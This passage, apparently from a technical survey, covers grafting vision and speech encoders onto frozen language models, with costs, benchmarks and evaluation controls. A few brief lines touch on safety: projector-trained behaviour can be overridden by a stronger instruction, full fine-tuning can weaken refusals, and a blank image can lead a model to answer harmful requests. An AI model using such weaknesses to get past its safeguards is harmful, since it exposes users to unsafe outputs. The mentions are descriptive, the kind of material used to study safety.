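| System | Parts trained | Examples | Hardware and time | GPU-hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniGPT-4 (2023) | One linear layer | 5 million captions, then 3,500 descriptions | 4 A100s for 10 hours, then one for 7 minutes | 40 |
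| LLaVA (2023) | Projector, then projector and backbone | 595,000 captions, then 158,000 conversation examples three times over | 8 A100s for up to 14 hours | up to 112 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (2023) | Projector, then projector and backbone | 558,000 captions, then 665,000 conversation examples | 8 A100s for 26 hours | 208 |
| Mini-Gemini, 34B (2024) | Projectors, then projectors and backbone | 1.2 million captions, then 1.5 million conversations | 32 A800s for up to 48 hours | up to 1,536 |

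### A frozen backbone of 743 billion parameters

MiniGPT-4 scored low on MMMU, as was typical of early grafts with frozen backbones. Lee and colleagues' GLM-5.2 graft, described in October 2026, did far better, although they too trained only a small projector. They repeated the experiment with an unrelated backbone, the 550-billion-parameter Nemotron-3-Ultra. They also gave each model the same questions without the images. BLINK, the third benchmark, tests visual perception.

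| Benchmark | Guessing | GLM-5.2, no image | GLM-5.2, image | Nemotron, no image | Nemotron, image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMMU | 26.4% | 63.6% | 71.4% | 60.9% | 67.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | 12.2% | 42.3% | 56.8% | 39.7% | 56.9% |
| BLINK, one image | 41.9% | 41.7% | 50.9% | 41.2% | 56.6% |
| BLINK, several images | 37.1% | 37.8% | 39.6% | 38.1% | 46.9% |

The images added 7.8 points to GLM-5.2's MMMU score and 14.5 to its MMMU-Pro score.

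The encoder, MoonViT, comes from Kimi K2.6, a model that already accepts images. The projector started as Kimi's own, adapted to each new backbone with the linear map described earlier. This initialization replaced LLaVA's caption stage, so the study doesn't show how well a randomly initialized projector would do on the same data.

The main stage used 131,072 conversations about images from 13 public sources, each seen twice, over 2,048 steps. Another model, Kimi-K3, wrote the text. Every reply had an empty reasoning section, and as a side effect the trained projector led the backbone to skip its reasoning when it answered questions about images. Even with reasoning mode switched on, only 19% of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3's MMMU-Pro replies contained any reasoning.

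Lee and colleagues repaired this with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the better ones more likely. They turned 16,384 competition mathematics problems into pictures of text, so the model had to read the image to solve them. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem. Half the reward was for a correct final answer, a quarter for correct formatting and a quarter for including reasoning. Training again changed only the projector. After about 150 updates, MMMU-Pro scores had risen by 5.4 points for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, 5.7 for the 8-billion model and 0.8 for the 14-billion model, but had fallen by 1.0 for the 32-billion model. The larger models had kept more of their reasoning, so they had less to recover.

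A projector trained on one style of reply changed how the model behaved whenever an image was present. This side effect matters for any graft that leaves the language model frozen.

**Scaling.** The two largest backbones, GLM-5.2 and Nemotron-3-Ultra, scored within 0.1 points of each other on MMMU-Pro and about 12 points above the Qwen3 grafts' plateau. Lee and colleagues trained them with different settings from the Qwen3 grafts, so size may not explain the whole gain. They conclude from the near-equal scores that the limit lies in the task and not in the language model. This evidence is thin because both grafts used the same encoder, which could impose the same limit on each. A later graft onto GLM-5.3, trained with the GLM-5.2 recipe, reached 62.9% on MMMU-Pro. Its generation settings differed somewhat, but the score makes a ceiling at 57% unlikely.

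The image raised GLM-5.2's accuracy on some tasks and lowered it on others. On BLINK, it raised accuracy by 24.4 points on spatial relations and 20.2 on relative depth, but lowered it by 14.1 points on judging which of two surfaces is lighter. On MMMU, accuracy rose from 36.7% to 56.7% in accounting, where the figures are often only in the picture, and fell from 63.3% to 56.7% in art.

GLM-5.2 failed to give a readable answer to 44.5% of questions with several images, compared with 1.7% when it got the same questions without the images. The training data contained only single images, and the model did not learn to compare images from it.

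GLM-5.3 performed well under moderate noise and changes in brightness or colour. Extreme noise lowered its accuracy by 21.4 points, and a twelvefold increase in brightness lowered it by 17.5.

**How image tokens enter the model.** The projector might deliver objects already recognised, or only surface features such as colour and texture, which the backbone then assembles into objects. Lee and colleagues tested this on photographs of dogs on grass. The logit lens, a common method, compares the vectors at each layer with the output vocabulary. By this measure, the patches showing the dog matched the word "dog" only from the middle layers onwards, which would mean the backbone recognises the dog.

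But the logit lens ignores what the remaining layers would do to a vector, so Lee and colleagues used a Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change in the vector would alter the final score for the word. With this lens, the dog patches matched "dog" by layer 12 of 78. A linear classifier on the projector's output already separated object from background with an AUC of 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The backbone's layers raised the AUC by at most 0.03. Yet the image tokens resembled no particular word at the input, where their closest match in the embedding table had a cosine similarity of 0.059, against 0.057 for random vectors.

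Adding the "cat" direction to the image tokens of a dog photograph made "cat" overtake "dog" in at least 22 of 24 trials, and the model still usually reported the dog's colour correctly. Adding random directions to the image tokens, or the "cat" direction to the question's text, had almost no effect. This is good evidence that GLM-5.2 receives object identity in a usable form from the projector. The same intervention on three smaller Qwen3 grafts changed at most one answer in 12, even though those models answered the original questions correctly, so the evidence doesn't extend to them.

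The reported experiments used about 4,800 hours on H100 processors, 940 on H200s and 120 on B200s, not counting failed and preliminary work. Lee and colleagues don't break this down by model, so how much compute the GLM-5.2 projector took is unknown. They also list as limits that they used only one family of encoders and one set of conversations, based each main result on a single run, and tested only on multiple-choice benchmarks.

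The study did not test refusals, so it gives no harmful-answer rate for any of its grafts. It does describe any guarantee about behaviour trained into the projector as weak, because with a frozen backbone such behaviour acts like an instruction in the prompt, which a stronger instruction can override.

### Surrogate grafting

Even when the backbone is frozen, every training step runs forward and backward through the whole language model. Yue and colleagues reduced this computation by training the encoder with a smaller surrogate model, then attaching the encoder to the full model.

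They built the surrogate from Llama-70B. For 300 text samples, they compared the next-token probabilities implied by each layer with the model's final probabilities. Around layer 40 of 80, the two began to converge steadily. They kept the layers before that point and the last layer, and replaced everything between with a single trainable layer. The surrogate has 37 billion parameters. Because its early layers are exact copies, it receives image tokens in the same form as Llama-70B does.

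Yue and colleagues first trained the projector and the replacement layer on LLaVA-1.5's conversation data plus 500,000 text-only instructions. They then froze the surrogate and trained the projector and the last eight layers of the CLIP encoder on the same image conversations. Finally, they connected the encoder and projector to the original Llama-70B without further training, a step they call zero-shot grafting.

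The table compares the result with the results of training the encoder directly against a frozen Llama-70B and of training all of Llama-70B's weights on images. SEED-Bench and MMBench are general tests of image understanding, GQA tests reasoning about the objects in a scene, and VizWiz uses photographs and questions from blind users.

| Benchmark | Encoder trained on frozen Llama-70B | Zero-shot graft | All of Llama-70B trained |
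| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| POPE | 82.7% | 87.0% | 84.8% |
| SEED-Bench | 59.8% | 65.4% | 63.6% |
| MMBench | 58.8% | 65.6% | 71.8% |
| GQA | 54.4% | 51.9% | 62.4% |
| VizWiz | 47.4% | 40.0% | 53.0% |

In Yue and colleagues' tests, the zero-shot graft had an overall average score of 0.626 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.654 for full training. Full training needed 30% of its data to match the graft. The graft provided most of the benefit of full training without changing Llama-70B's weights.

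The 45% saving applies to a further step that gives up this property. Yue and colleagues started from the surrogate-trained encoder and trained all of Llama-70B on 20% of the usual data, which raised the average to 0.670. Including the surrogate stages, this took 19.2 hours on 128 A100s, compared with 34.8 hours for full training from the ordinary CLIP encoder. The zero-shot graft alone took 13.6 hours.

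The method depends on leaving the surrogate's early layers unchanged. When Yue and colleagues also trained some of them in a trial with Llama-3B, the surrogate's POPE score rose to 84.4%, but its encoder scored only 22.3% when they moved it to the real model. The surrogates are also large; one for Qwen2.5-72B would have 56 billion parameters. Yue and colleagues advise against the method for language models of 3 or 8 billion parameters, since ordinary training is already affordable at that size.

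### What to freeze

Freezing the backbone saves more memory than time. Training with Adam, the usual optimiser, requires storing a gradient and two running averages for every trained weight. That means 21 billion extra numbers for a backbone of 7 billion parameters, compared with 63 million for a projector that is a two-layer perceptron. Freezing the backbone reduces computation by only about a third, because training still has to backpropagate through every layer to reach the projector.

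Keeping the language model frozen gives less control over the form of its answers. InstructBLIP trained only its Q-Former on instructions, and it tended to answer "yes" even when the user asked for a detailed explanation. Liu and colleagues attributed this partly to the frozen language model, because a few image tokens had to determine the length of the reply. Yue and colleagues' Llama-3B, also never trained on images, did not reliably follow instructions to answer in a single word. A stronger backbone and clearer prompts should reduce this problem, as Lee and colleagues' results with single images suggest.

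LoRA also saves memory, but it may not adapt the backbone enough. Yue and colleagues applied it to Llama-70B at rank 8, using only the query and key matrices. A training step took 14.2 seconds instead of 20.5, but the model performed worse than with full training and didn't learn in fewer steps. They say that matching full training's performance takes a rank of about 128 across all layers, which makes LoRA about as slow. However, they were arguing for a rival method, and rank 8 on two types of matrix is a weak version of LoRA, so it is worth trying higher ranks and other matrices before rejecting it.

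Full training gives the best scores on several tasks, but it is the only one of the three options that overwrites the released weights, which can weaken both text ability and refusals. For a capable backbone and single images, it is sensible to train only a projector first and add LoRA if the results fall short, preferably so that plain text bypasses it. Full training suits developers who have enough data and are prepared to repeat the safety training.

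### A worked budget

LLaVA-1.5 makes a convenient example. Assume that an A100 rents for $2 an hour; actual prices vary by provider and over time.

1. The caption stage used 8 processors for 6 hours, or 48 GPU-hours. At $2 each, that costs $96.
2. The conversation stage used 8 processors for 20 hours, or 160 GPU-hours, which costs $320.
3. One complete run therefore costs $416. Few people get everything right the first time, and four complete runs would come to about $1,660.

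At the same rate, the zero-shot graft onto Llama-70B costs about $3,500, the version with further training $4,900, and full training from the start $8,900. All the models in Lee and colleagues' experiments together cost roughly $17,600, assuming a flat $3 an hour for their newer processors.

These sums leave out the cost of training the released models. A graft is cheap because nearly all the computation went into that earlier training. Training a language model with 13 billion parameters on two trillion tokens takes about 1.6 × 10²³ operations, using a standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token. An A100 running at 40% of its peak speed would need nearly 350,000 hours for that, or about $700,000 at the same rental price. This is about 1,700 times the cost of the whole LLaVA-1.5 run and 7,000 times that of its caption stage, and it excludes the encoder, the safety training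 and any failed attempts.

Generating data can also cost money. LLaVA used GPT-4 to generate its conversations, while Lee and colleagues used Kimi-K3 to generate theirs and GPT-5.6 Luna to check and grade the mathematics. Reusing a public dataset avoids that expense.

At two bytes per weight, GLM-5.2 occupies about 1.5 terabytes, so just holding it in memory takes 19 processors with 80 gigabytes each. Training a projector for it is therefore practical mainly for those who can already run the model.

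### Skill and public code

The LLaVA team released its code, generated data and trained models, and the MiniGPT-4 and surrogate-grafting teams published their code. Lee and colleagues describe their recipe in detail but don't link to code. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) uses LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B for its training experiments because their training pipelines are fully reproducible and their data are public. It trains LLaVA-1.5 with the official settings of one pass over the data, 128 examples per step and a learning rate of 0.00002.

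With these tools, someone who has already fine-tuned a language model can probably reproduce LLaVA-1.5 on one rented machine within days. Moving to a new backbone takes more care, because the image tokens must go in the right place in that model's chat format and the loss must be computed on the right tokens. A 70-billion-parameter model also requires dividing the weights among many machines. In Yue and colleagues' runs, both the processors and the network between them limited the speed.

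A training run can be working even while its loss is level, so it is easy to stop one too early. In Lee and colleagues' Qwen3 runs, the loss stayed almost level for hundreds of steps and then fell suddenly. With the 14-billion-parameter model, the drop came at step 647 in the standard setup and at step 1,230 in one variant. A quick check is to remove the images and measure the loss again. Before the drop, the loss was about 0.9 with images and 4.0 without them, so the projector was already passing on useful information.

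## Training an audio graft

Sound differs from images in two ways that matter for training. Longer recordings produce longer inputs, whereas software can scale any photograph to a fixed size. Speech also often comes with a transcript of every word in order, while a caption mentions only a few of the things in a picture. Developers can train the graft to output the transcript, to make the recording affect the backbone as the transcript would if given as a written prompt, or to make the connector's output match the embeddings of the transcript's words.

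### Thirty seconds of speech

Whisper's encoder processes sound in 30-second windows. Software first converts each window into a spectrogram, a table of the energy in each frequency band, with one column for every 10 milliseconds and 3,000 columns in all. The encoder turns this table into 1,500 vectors, one for every 20 milliseconds of sound.

People speak about one syllable every 150 milliseconds, a figure Held, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use in *Distilling an End-to-End Voice Assistant Without Instruction Training Data* to show the mismatch between speech and text. The encoder produces 50 vectors per second, so each syllable takes up seven or eight. At 150 words a minute, an ordinary pace for English, the encoder's 30-second window holds 75 words, or roughly 100 text tokens, which works out to 20 vectors per word. If the vector sequence weren't shortened, 82 seconds of audio would fill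 Vicuna's context window of 4,096 tokens.

The simplest way to shorten the sequence is to join neighbouring vectors, as patch merging does for images. Joining every five vectors of 1,024 numbers into one of 5,120 reduces 1,500 vectors to 300, or four per word. Convolutional layers, which combine neighbouring vectors using trained weights, can shorten the sequence further. *Audio-Native Speech Recognition with a Frozen Discrete-Diffusion Language Model* (Khurdula, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses three such layers, each of which halves the length, from 1,500 vectors to 750, 375 and then 188, or two and a half per word.

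A ten-minute recording still comes to 6,000 vectors after fivefold stacking, too many for Vicuna. Whisper's standard software also pads every clip to 30 seconds, so a three-second question produces 1,500 vectors, nine-tenths of them for silence. Khurdula and colleagues block attention to the padding and cut long recordings at the quietest moment near a 13-second target to avoid splitting words.

### Training on transcripts alone

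*An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for LLM with Strong ASR Capacity* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the most direct recipe, SLAM-ASR (ASR is automatic speech recognition). It freezes a speech encoder and a chat model and trains only the projector between them, a two-layer perceptron. The prompt contains the audio tokens and a request to transcribe them, and the loss is the one used for images, averaged over the transcript tokens. The projector has 19 million weights when the stacked input vectors have 5,120 numbers, the hidden layer has 2,048 units and the chat model has a width of 4,096.

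Training used the 960 hours of audiobooks in LibriSpeech and took four hours on four GPUs. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. It can exceed 100% if the model adds enough words. With an encoder already fine-tuned on LibriSpeech, the graft's error rate was 2.3% on the dataset's clean test recordings and 4.5% on the harder ones. *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed* (2025) trained a similar projector on only one V100 with 32 gigabytes of memory. That paper is about test-set contamination, which is a concern here because a language model may have been trained on the books behind the audiobooks.

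LibriSpeech scores are also a poor guide to accuracy on other recordings. *Measuring the Redundancy of Decoder Layers in SpeechLLMs* (Moumen, Sun and Woodland, 2026) repeated the recipe with six newer backbones of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Error rates ranged only from 2.0% to 2.7% on the clean test, but from 12% to 28% on a mixed collection of English speech. Adding LoRA to the best backbone, Qwen2.5-7B, lowered its error rate on the mixed collection from 12.2% to 11.0%.

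*Performance Evaluation of SLAM-ASR* (Kumar, Thorbecke and colleagues, 2024) compared the graft with an ordinary recogniser built on the same encoder. After training on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, both had an error rate of 2.6% on the LibriSpeech clean test set. On contact-centre calls, the graft's error rate was 69.7% and the recogniser's was 31.8%. On informal telephone conversations, the recogniser's was 38.5%, while the graft's exceeded 100% because the language model kept adding words that weren't spoken. Playing the audiobooks at half speed raised the graft's error rate to nearly 12%, and its errors also increased with length in recordings over about 30 seconds. The longest recordings produced only about 700 audio tokens, so the context window wasn't the cause. Training had apparently fitted the projector to the pace and sound of the training data.

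Kumar and colleagues also looked up the vocabulary entry nearest to each audio token and, with the backbone frozen, got mostly gibberish. With LoRA on the backbone, the nearest entries resembled the spoken words, and the error on contact-centre calls fell from 13.8% to 11.6% for a graft trained on such calls. The gibberish makes them doubt that the frozen version learns a real alignment between speech and text. That inference is weak, because image tokens in the GLM-5.2 graft resembled no particular word either, yet the backbone could use them.

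In *Zero-Shot Spoken Language Understanding with SLAM-ASR*, Rios, Sourabh and colleagues (2026) examined whether a backbone can do more with speech than transcribe it. For each of 11 languages, they trained a linear projector of 2.1 million parameters on transcription alone, with a backbone of under 4 billion parameters. They then tested the grafts on identifying the topic of a recording from a list of seven. Each score below is the mean of the accuracies for the individual topics, so guessing gives 14.3%.

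| Input to the same backbone | Mean over 11 languages | English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Audio tokens | 23.2% | 41.4% |
| The graft's own transcript, as text | 52.5% | not given separately |
| Correct transcript, as text | 71.5% | 73.0% |

The middle row shows that the audio tokens contained enough information for the backbone to write a transcript and often name the topic from it, but the backbone couldn't use the tokens directly. When the researchers asked a yes-or-no question about a recording, only half the replies were short answers, and most of the rest were transcripts. Transcription accuracy didn't predict which projectors would answer. French and Hindi had the same error rate, but the French graft answered 79% of the questions and the Hindi one 4%. The amount of data didn't predict it either. The Urdu projector answered 66% with 81 hours of speech, while the Hindi projector had 2,189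 hours.

These connectors were very small and each was trained once, so a larger one might do better. But the problem is probably the loss. Anything the projector produces that makes the backbone transcribe the speech lowers the loss, including audio tokens that always act as an instruction to transcribe. Similarly, the image projector had the side effect of turning off its backbone's reasoning.

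### Distillation from the text model

Distillation uses the backbone's output for a transcript as the training target, rather than the transcript itself. The frozen backbone runs once on the transcript and once on the audio tokens, and training adjusts the connector until the two outputs match. Nobody has to write answers to spoken questions, because the text model generates them.

Fixie AI's *Ultravox*, an open speech model with public training code, uses this method. Each training example consists of a recording, its transcript and a written continuation. At each of the continuation's T positions, the loss compares the two sets of probabilities for the next token:

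L = (1/T) · Σₜ Σᵥ P_text(v) · log( P_text(v) / P_audio(v) )

The inner sum, taken over every token v in the vocabulary, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if the probabilities agree exactly. Suppose the backbone gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 after the written question, and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 after the spoken one. The loss at that position is 0.9 · log 3 − 0.1 · log 7, or about 0.79. Matching all the probabilities gives the connector more information per example than a single correct token would. The target also reflects the text model's behaviour, so if the model would refuse a written request, the loss favours the same refusal for the spoken one.

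Training version 0.4 of Fixie AI's model took two to three hours on eight H100 processors, which is 16 to 24 GPU-hours, or about $50 to $70 at $3 per GPU-hour. Fixie AI's repository describes both the language model and the audio encoder as frozen. Held and colleagues estimated from the published code that a Llama 3 version was trained on about 10,000 hours of speech. According to the repository, an adapter (Fixie AI's word for the connector) keeps working after the language model it was made for is fine-tuned.

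Version 0.7 adds speech input to GLM 4.6, which is usually listed at 355 billion parameters. According to *Model Card for Ultravox*, training changed the adapter and the Whisper encoder but left GLM 4.6 frozen. The training data was a mix of transcribed speech with continuations generated by Llama 3.1 8B, speech translation sets and recordings of noise. The card lists eight B200 processors but no training time, and the figure for version 0.4 can't be used for version 0.7. The released file contains about 0.7 billion parameters, evidently the encoder and adapter without GLM 4.6.

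In the developer's own tests, version 0.7 scored 91.8% without a reasoning step on Big Bench Audio, a set of spoken reasoning questions, while earlier versions with backbones of 27 to 70 billion parameters scored 84% to 85%. The developer also measured word error on LibriSpeech, which fell much less, from 2.6–2.9% to 2.3%, so most of the reasoning gain probably comes from the stronger language model.

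**DiVA.** Held and colleagues' Distilled Voice Assistant, or DiVA, adds a second loss and simplifies the first. Its backbone is a frozen Llama 3 8B, and its connector is a Q-Former whose attention weights come from Whisper's own decoder. If the transcript has N tokens with embeddings t₁ to t_N, and the connector outputs a longer sequence of Q audio tokens a₁ to a_Q, the two losses are

L_in = Σₙ ‖tₙ − a_{Q−N+n}‖

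L_out = ‖h_audio − h_text‖

The first pulls the last N audio tokens towards the transcript's embeddings, leaving the other Q − N tokens free to carry other information. In the second, h is the backbone's final-layer output vector at the position where it predicts the first token of the reply. The backbone computes its probabilities from h using a fixed matrix, so equal vectors give equal probabilities. Comparing vectors of 4,096 numbers also avoids computing a probability for each of the roughly 128,000 entries in Llama 3's vocabulary.

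DiVA's training used 3,500 hours of English from CommonVoice, a collection of recordings of volunteers reading sentences aloud. It took 12 hours on a TPU v4-256 pod, which has 256 cores on 128 chips, so it used about 1,500 chip-hours. In 522 comparisons, 53 users preferred DiVA's answer to Qwen2-Audio's 72% of the time, though Qwen2-Audio was trained on far more speech. Some of that preference will be due to the two systems' different language models.

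Held and colleagues also trained versions with only one of the losses. Translation scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations.

| Loss | Spoken questions | Emotion, sarcasm and humour | Translation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 55.2 | 48.7 | 13.8 |
| Output only | 52.6 | 34.7 | 0.5 |
| Input only | 35.4 | 32.2 | 0.0 |

When trained with the output loss alone, the model replied to whatever the speaker had said and ignored written instructions. When asked to translate, it produced the right language 1.4% of the time, compared with 74% for the full version. This is expected because the output loss rewards a direct reply to the speech, while translation requires applying a separate instruction to it. When trained with the input loss alone, the model often wrote incoherent text, even though the loss was low. Small differences between an audio token and a word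 embedding can evidently have large effects after 32 layers.

Replacing DiVA's connector with a perceptron reduced its score on spoken questions to 29.5, and starting the Q-Former from random weights reduced it to 47.6, so a Q-Former with trained attention is worth reusing.

In *Language-Aware Distillation for Multilingual Instruction-Following Speech LLMs with ASR-Only Supervision*, Gopal, Wu and colleagues (2026) extended the method to six languages, using 5,870 hours of transcribed speech and four H100s. A single set of queries worked poorly for the less common languages, so they gave each language its own set and trained a small network to choose between them. On spoken instructions in Indonesian, this raised GPT-4.1's rating of the answers from 3.04 to 3.71 out of 5. The text-only backbone scored 4.02 on the written versions of the instructions.

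A project can be large even when the backbone is frozen. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained their own 350-million-parameter speech encoder on 110,000 hours of transcribed speech for *Freeze-Omni*, a system that also speaks its answers. The last training stage for speech input was much smaller. They had the frozen backbone, Qwen2-7B, write the answers in 60,000 conversations, converted the questions to synthetic speech, and trained only a set of prompt vectors to reproduce those answers. This is also distillation, but from finished answers instead of probabilities.

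### Matching the text embeddings

Both approaches so far run the language model at every training step. *SpeechMapper* (Mohapatra, Zanon Boito and Calapodescu, 2026) avoids this for most of its training by loading only the language model's embedding table and training the connector to output the rows for the words in the transcript. The compute needed for this stage therefore hardly depends on the number of layers in the language model.

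The connector's output is longer than the transcript, so they extend the target with copies of a padding embedding, which the backbone can ignore later. The loss is

L = α · MSE_words + (10 − α) · MSE_padding − γ · cos

MSE is the mean squared difference between the connector's vectors and the target embeddings, and cos is their cosine similarity. The first term includes the first padding vector because the model must learn where the sentence ends. Separate weights keep the long run of padding from dominating the loss. Mohapatra and colleagues set α to 5 and γ to 100.

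The connector has 277 million parameters, far more than a SLAM projector. This stage used LibriSpeech's 960 hours and took four days on four V100s. A second stage of 1,000 steps, about an hour and a half on one A100, connects the complete frozen backbone and adds the ordinary transcription loss:

L₂ = (1 − σ) · L_transcription + σ · L_MSE

where L_MSE consists of the first two terms above. With σ = 0, a Llama 3.1 8B graft that was asked to translate used the target language only 57% of the time and often fell back on English. With σ = 0.9, it used the target language 87% of the time. Keeping the audio tokens close to word embeddings thus limited the drift towards transcribing everything. On questions about spoken passages, the best version that had no training on such questions scored 75%, compared with 89% for a separate speech recogniser that passed its transcript to the same language model.

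The padding is wasteful because the backbone receives vectors that represent no words. *Align, Integrate, and Fire* (Issam, Semerci and colleagues, September 2026) trains a connector that outputs one vector per text token.

1. Two convolutional layers and a small transformer convert the encoder's output into a shorter series of frames f₁, f₂ and so on. The connector also predicts a weight αᵢ between 0 and 1 for each frame.
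2. During training, an algorithm called dynamic time warping divides the frames into consecutive stretches, one for each token of the transcript, so that frames and embeddings match as closely as possible.
3. The connector averages the frames in stretch j to get zⱼ = Σ αᵢfᵢ / Σ αᵢ. The loss pulls zⱼ towards the embedding of token j and pushes the weights in the stretch to add up to 1.
4. In use there is no transcript. The connector adds up the weights and outputs a vector each time the total reaches 1. If three frames have weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, the first two and half of the third form one vector, and the other half of the third counts towards the next.

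On LibriSpeech, the number of vectors equalled the number of transcript tokens in 82% to 84% of recordings and differed by at most one in 97%. At the pace assumed above, half a minute of speech would become about 100 vectors, a third as many as stacking by five produces.

The connector has 97 million parameters and trained in six and a half hours on one A100, using precomputed encoder outputs. With Llama 3.1 as the backbone, whose layers were not run during training, it had a word error rate of 5.1% on LibriSpeech's clean test, compared with 9.4% for *SpeechMapper* at the same stage. On FLEURS, which contains sentences from Wikipedia read aloud, its error rate was 17.2%, compared with 30.2% for *SpeechMapper*. Both take their encoder from a full speech recogniser that had an error rate of 8.1% on FLEURS, so both connectors lost information that the encoder had supplied.

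Issam and colleagues then tried distillation through only the first few layers of the backbone. Transcription was best when they compared the audio and text runs after layer 1 of 32, and translation was best when they compared them after layer 12. Comparing them at the last layer was worse for both. Transcription requires little more than identifying the words, while translation seems to benefit from matching the meaning the model builds up by the middle of the network.

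The table gives the published processor hours for training. Hours on different processors aren't equivalent, because an H100 does several times as much work per hour as a V100.

| Method | Speech used | Hardware and time | Processor-hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SLAM-ASR | 960 hours | 4 GPUs for 4 hours | 16 |
| Rios and colleagues' projectors | 81 hours for Urdu, 2,189 for Hindi | 1 H200 for about 15 hours per language | 15 |
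| Ultravox 0.4 | about 10,000 hours for a Llama 3 version | 8 H100s for 2 to 3 hours | 16 to 24 |
| DiVA | 3,500 hours | TPU v4-256 for 12 hours | about 1,500 |
| SpeechMapper | 960 hours | 4 V100s for 4 days, then 1 A100 for 1.5 hours | about 386 |
| One vector per token | LibriSpeech, up to 960 hours | 1 A100 for 6.5 hours | 6.5 |

For a general voice interface, distillation with a frozen backbone is the best starting point, because it trains the connector on the answers the model should give and public code exists. Matching embeddings is a good option when the backbone is too large to run during training. Training on transcription alone is enough if only transcripts are needed, provided the training recordings resemble those the system will receive.

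### A graft without an encoder

All of these methods rely on an encoder that has already learned to analyse speech. Khurdula and colleagues first tried to do without one, using DiffusionGemma, a 26-billion-parameter model that accepts images but not sound. It generates text by starting with a row of random tokens and replacing them over several passes. The researchers cut the raw audio into short frames and passed these through a shallow projector. The word error rate stayed near 94%, and the model wrote fluent text unrelated to the recordings.

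With Whisper-small's frozen encoder in front of the projector, the error rate eventually fell to 6.6% on 100 LibriSpeech recordings. The trained parts, a convolutional projector and LoRA matrices, had 42 million parameters, and the English training set was only 100 hours. Whisper-small had been trained on about 680,000 hours, which gives an idea of how much a small connector would have to learn without a pretrained encoder.

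The comparison doesn't isolate the encoder's effect, because the encoder was not the only change. Training also stalled with the encoder in place. The training signal reached the projector mainly through the backbone's attention to the audio tokens. These tokens were random at the start, so the backbone learned to attend little to them. This left the projector with almost no training signal, and the tokens stayed useless.

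Khurdula and colleagues broke this deadlock with a loss that bypasses attention. They multiplied each audio token directly by the backbone's output matrix to get probabilities for words. Connectionist temporal classification, a standard method, then added up the probability of every way to spread the transcript over the audio tokens, allowing repeats and blanks. The loss fell from 24 to 8.6 in about 300 steps, and the graft began to learn. They don't report an encoder-free run with the same loss, so the deadlock may account for some of the 94%. Their explanation that a shallow projector can't learn to analyse sound on its own is still plausible.

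The loss curve was a poor guide here too. At one point the model predicted half the tokens correctly and the loss was still falling, but the words it decoded from the audio tokens were just the most common ones in English, "the of to he". Khurdula and colleagues therefore read sample transcripts twice per pass through the data.

### Words, tone and background sound

A speaker can say "that's just great" with delight or with contempt, and the transcript is the same. None of the three recipes trains the connector to preserve the difference. Transcription rewards only getting the words right. Distillation trains the connector so that the backbone responds to speech as it does to the written words, which gives both tones the same target. Embedding matching even trains the connector to move both recordings towards identical vectors. Issam and colleagues acknowledge that their method may discard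 tone and rhythm. The connector may also lose the speaker's identity and background sounds, such as a dog barking, unless the transcript mentions them.

DiVA's results on emotion don't necessarily contradict this, because people tend to say sad things in a sad voice, and in many of the test examples the words alone give the emotion away. It scored 50.6 and 41.3 on two emotion recognition tests, the best of the six models that Held and colleagues compared. On sarcasm and humour, where tone matters more, it scored 52.6% and 50.2%, no better than chance. Held and colleagues say that this limit is unavoidable with their loss, because a model trained with it can learn only cues that are also present in the words. Fixie AI likewise describes understanding emotion and timing as a future aim for Ultravox. The noise recordings in version 0.7's training data may help it follow speech in noisy places,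 but it wouldn't necessarily learn to describe the noise.

To learn about tone and other sounds, a graft needs an encoder that preserves them and training examples whose answers depend on them. According to Ma and colleagues, SALMONN uses Whisper for speech and a second encoder, BEATs, for other audio, and trains a Q-Former and LoRA matrices on a range of audio tasks. Qwen2-Audio was trained on many tasks with written instructions. Held and colleagues report that its training used more than 370,000 hours of audio, while Rios and colleagues report 520,000.

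Even that much data doesn't guarantee success. Qwen-Audio transcribed 30% of a sample of 50 spoken questions instead of answering them. Qwen2-Audio and SALMONN labelled most of the emotional recordings neutral, and the first Qwen-Audio called more than 90% of them sad. The first Qwen-Audio was the only model to beat chance on humour, with 54.5%. A developer who needs a model to recognise tone should test it with recordings of the same sentence spoken in different ways, so that the model can't infer the answer from the words.

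## Checking what the graft can do and what text ability it lost

Models can answer some image benchmark questions without seeing the image. *MMGist* (2026) reports that models given only the text correctly answered 66.7% of the questions in AI2D, a test on diagrams, and 51.2% in MMMU. Some questions have only one plausible answer option regardless of the image, and others ask for facts that a language model has already learned. A graft keeps its backbone's knowledge, so it can score fairly well even if the connector passes on nothing useful.

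A developer has to check whether the graft uses the new input and whether the language model still handles text as well as it did before.

### Removing or replacing the image

The usual control is to run the benchmark again without the images. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), adding the image raised the average accuracy of six open models by 16 to 45 points on questions written to depend on the picture.

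When the backbone is frozen, a control run without image tokens measures only the original language model, because nothing passes through the connector. The run therefore misses tendencies that the connector learned in training, such as skipping the reasoning or favouring "yes", which appear only when the prompt contains an image. Other controls can reveal them.

| Control | What it shows when accuracy drops | What can distort it |
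| --- | --- | --- |
| No image | Having the image helped | The model may decline to answer, or reason more than it does with an image |
| Blank image | The picture's content helped, beyond the mere presence of image tokens | A uniform picture is unlike the training images |
| Image from another question | The model used this particular picture | A wrong picture can mislead, so accuracy may fall below the no-image score |

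*Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) points out that even a blank image isn't neutral, since it can make a model answer harmful requests. The Polish benchmark paper *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026) adds a control that removes the question but keeps the image and the answer options. If accuracy stays high, the options reveal the answer.

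Lee and colleagues ran the no-image control for their GLM grafts but did not test blank or mismatched images. Their extreme-noise test is close to a blank-image test. GLM-5.3 scored 41.3% on 1,550 MMMU-Pro questions with the noisy images and 41.9% on the full set of 1,730 with no images. The scores are similar, so the image tokens themselves probably did little harm.

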